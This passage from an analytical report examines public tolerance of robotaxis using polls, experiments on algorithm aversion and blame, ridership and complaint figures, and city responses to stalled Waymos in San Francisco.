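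These answers reflect demand more than tolerance. Someone who would never ride a motorcycle may not object to other people riding one. The Toronto result is closer to a measure of tolerance because it concerns what residents would allow on their streets.

### Cities where robotaxis have run for years

GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that support for driverless cars in San Francisco rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), which dates the later poll of voters to July 10–20, 2025, reports that strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

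GrowSF is a local advocacy group that favours the technology. The first poll also dates from September 2023, a month after Cruise's cars had blocked streets and collided with a fire truck, which makes the later improvement look larger. Some of that improvement may reflect Cruise's disappearance.

A 2026 poll for the San Francisco Chronicle found less enthusiasm. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% viewed them negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The question offered a middle answer, which probably drew people away from both sides. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, months after the December 2025 blackout.

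In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 811 Bay Area residents who had encountered robotaxis as passengers, drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. Of these respondents, 61% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 13% nationally. Trust was 82% among passengers and 43 to 45% in the other groups.

The 61% depends on the mix of people in the sample, since 376 of the 811 were passengers. If passengers were a tenth of the population and each group's trust stayed the same, the overall figure would be about 48%, still far above 13%. Guirado and colleagues caution that people who like new technology may choose to live in the Bay Area. People who already trust robotaxis are also more likely to ride in them, so riding does not explain the whole gap between passengers and others.

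Familiarity seems to ease some worries but not others. About 45% of passengers were concerned about system malfunctions, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, around 55% were concerned about unpredictable human behaviour.

A survey in Los Angeles County gives less support to the idea that exposure builds trust. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any mode of transport in the survey. Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year, so seeing the cars on the road may not be enough to build trust. More respondents considered driverless cars safe from harassment and crime (23%) than said the same of Uber or Lyft (17%).

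National opinion has softened a little. In the September 2025 edition of YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 19% expected driverless cars to improve road safety and 39% expected them to worsen it. By May 2026, the figures were 28% and 32%. Views on congestion changed less, with positive views rising from 20% to 25% and negative views falling from 31% to 28%. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 even though more of them considered using it.

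### Machine errors and human errors

Experiments give some support to the idea that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In a 2015 series by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and earned money for accuracy. Those who had watched the model forecast and make some mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also watched it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar errors.

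Some of this may be reasonable, because a whole fleet may share a software mistake, while a human driver who makes a mistake might just be having a bad day.

People also say they want a large safety margin. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked people in China how much risk they would accept from self-driving and human-driven vehicles, and found that self-driving ones would have to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. Waymo already meets that standard for injury crashes, though it has not driven far enough to show the same for deaths. Yet only 7% of Americans in the YouGov survey thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one with an average driver, so most people either have not heard the figures or don't believe them.

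Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attributed the high demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. The YouGov answers slightly support the second explanation, since 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, while 65% thought the same of a car driven by an average driver. A sober, careful driver has a reason to want a driverless car to be safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers.

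The evidence on blame is mixed. Liu and Du (2022) described equivalent crashes to 1,045 people in four experiments, with either the human or the automation at fault. When the automation was at fault, participants judged the crash more harshly and thought the victim deserved more compensation. But Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when only one of the two made an error, people mainly blamed the one that erred, and when both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. Both studies concerned cars in which a person and a machine share control, so neither directly tests opinion about robotaxis.

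These experiments all concern crashes or bad forecasts, so their results may not carry over to stalls. A crash suggests the car was not careful enough, while a bystander could see a stall as excessive care or as incompetence.

### Reactions to hesitation

Research on hesitation itself is much thinner, and most of it looks at only one of the people involved.

Passengers may like some caution. Basu and colleagues (2017) had 15 people try different automated driving styles in a simulator. They tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own, though they believed it matched how they drove. This was a small study of ordinary driving, so the preference may not apply to long stops, such as waiting five minutes behind a parked van.

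Pedestrians can benefit from the same caution that delays drivers. In a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, about one in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one (Batur and Pendyala, 2026, *America meets the self-driving car*). People who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to say so. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of trust among pedestrians who met real robotaxis at junctions without signals, but it did not measure the patience of drivers behind the cars.

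The best evidence of what drivers behind driverless cars tolerate is how they drive. Human drivers followed Lyft's hesitant test cars closely at junctions and left smaller gaps when cutting in ahead of Waymos. They may have been impatient, or may simply have been using the available space.

In a 1968 field experiment, Doob and Gross kept a car stopped after the light turned green and timed how long the driver behind took to honk. Drivers honked sooner at an old, cheap car than at a new, expensive one, so their patience depended on whom they thought they were waiting for. Repeating the experiment with a robotaxi and an ordinary car would show whether drivers honk sooner at the robotaxi.

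Researchers have used a similar comparison for crosswalks. They showed all viewers the same clips of human-driven cars and told them that a random half of the cars were self-driving. The same method could be used with clips of a car pausing in the road to separate dislike of self-driving cars from dislike of waiting.

People may also mind a pause less if they can tell why the car has stopped. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) showed people animations of robots and found that viewers were more certain of what a robot was doing when it visibly prepared before acting. Hazard lights on a stalled robotaxi signal to other drivers that something is wrong, but not how long the car will stay stopped.

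### What people do

Ridership suggests more acceptance than the surveys do. By September 2025 Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly, and a year later it made about 1.5 million.

But a small minority of people can account for many rides. If each customer took four rides a month, about 375,000 people, or 1% of California's population, could account for 1.5 million rides a month. The service can grow quickly while most residents remain wary of it. Ridership also doesn't measure what the people stuck behind the cars will tolerate, since they aren't customers who can cancel.

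The robotaxi complaint rate is evidently not a good measure of public annoyance at obstruction. Robotaxi Tracker gives 13 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 480 complaints over about 3.7 million completed trips. The rate was down by two per 100,000 from the previous quarter, even though the last quarter included the San Francisco blackout.

People who are not customers may not know where to complain about a driverless car. San Francisco's transportation authority warned in 2023 that many would not think of calling 911 about a stopped car, according to the California State Assembly. Others post a video instead. A low number of complaints can therefore mean either that the public is patient or that nobody is collecting the complaints.

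City governments have been less patient than customers. During the July 4 holiday in 2026, several Waymos in San Francisco ran out of battery and tow trucks had to clear them from traffic. Later that week, Supervisor Connie Chan said she was working on a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the companies "need to do better" but added that he had seen improvements.

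The proposed fee would apply to particular failures and leave the service running. That fits public opinion, since many people want more rules but not a ban. City resistance is an imperfect measure of public tolerance, however, because a city that has not restricted robotaxis may lack the power to do so.

### Why robotaxis might face a double standard

A delivery driver who double-parks for five minutes annoys people but rarely makes the news. If people judge a stalled robotaxi more harshly, there are several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

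If the hostility comes from novelty, it should fade as people get used to the cars. San Francisco's polls fit this, as does Gallup's (2026) finding that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people has fallen seven points since 2023. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the Chronicle that people were once very scared of elevators too. The comparison is limited because a stuck elevator does not block the street. The Los Angeles figures also suggest that living near robotaxis is not enough by itself to reduce hostility.

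People may also resent having nobody to reason with. In the YouGov survey, 49% named a lack of human assistance as a drawback of driverless taxis. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and that people who have ridden in a driverless car want this just as much. This objection may therefore persist as people get used to the cars. It has some basis, because a stall that a driver could end in seconds can last until a recovery crew arrives.

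Feelings about the company also matter. *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, based on interviews with 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's test cars, found that those who viewed the brand favourably tended to trust the vehicles more. In the Chronicle's poll, 30% of progressives opposed self-driving cars, compared with 10% of moderates. Both groups live in the same city with the same stalled cars, so obstruction alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Templeton suggested that mistrust of corporations might explain it.

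Part of that mistrust concerns jobs and money. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars* reports that in a study of 4,631 Americans, 85% expected driverless cars to cost drivers their jobs and nearly 46% expected them to widen inequality. Behram Wali of the University of California, San Diego, said people were asking "who benefits and who bears the costs" (UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*). The data are from late 2021, before most Americans could have encountered a robotaxi, so stalls cannot have caused these views. But the views could make people less forgiving when a car stalls.

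Simultaneous failures are another plausible reason for anger, but little survey evidence supports this. The Chronicle's poll found opinion largely favourable after the blackout, but there is no earlier result for the same question, so the poll cannot show how much the blackout reduced support.

Lack of consent may be the most lasting of these grievances. Three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and Batur and Pendyala found this view just as common among people who have ridden in driverless cars. Riding makes people more comfortable with the cars but apparently no more willing to leave the decisions to others. The question was about AI in transportation generally, so the answers do not show how many stalls people would accept if they had that say.
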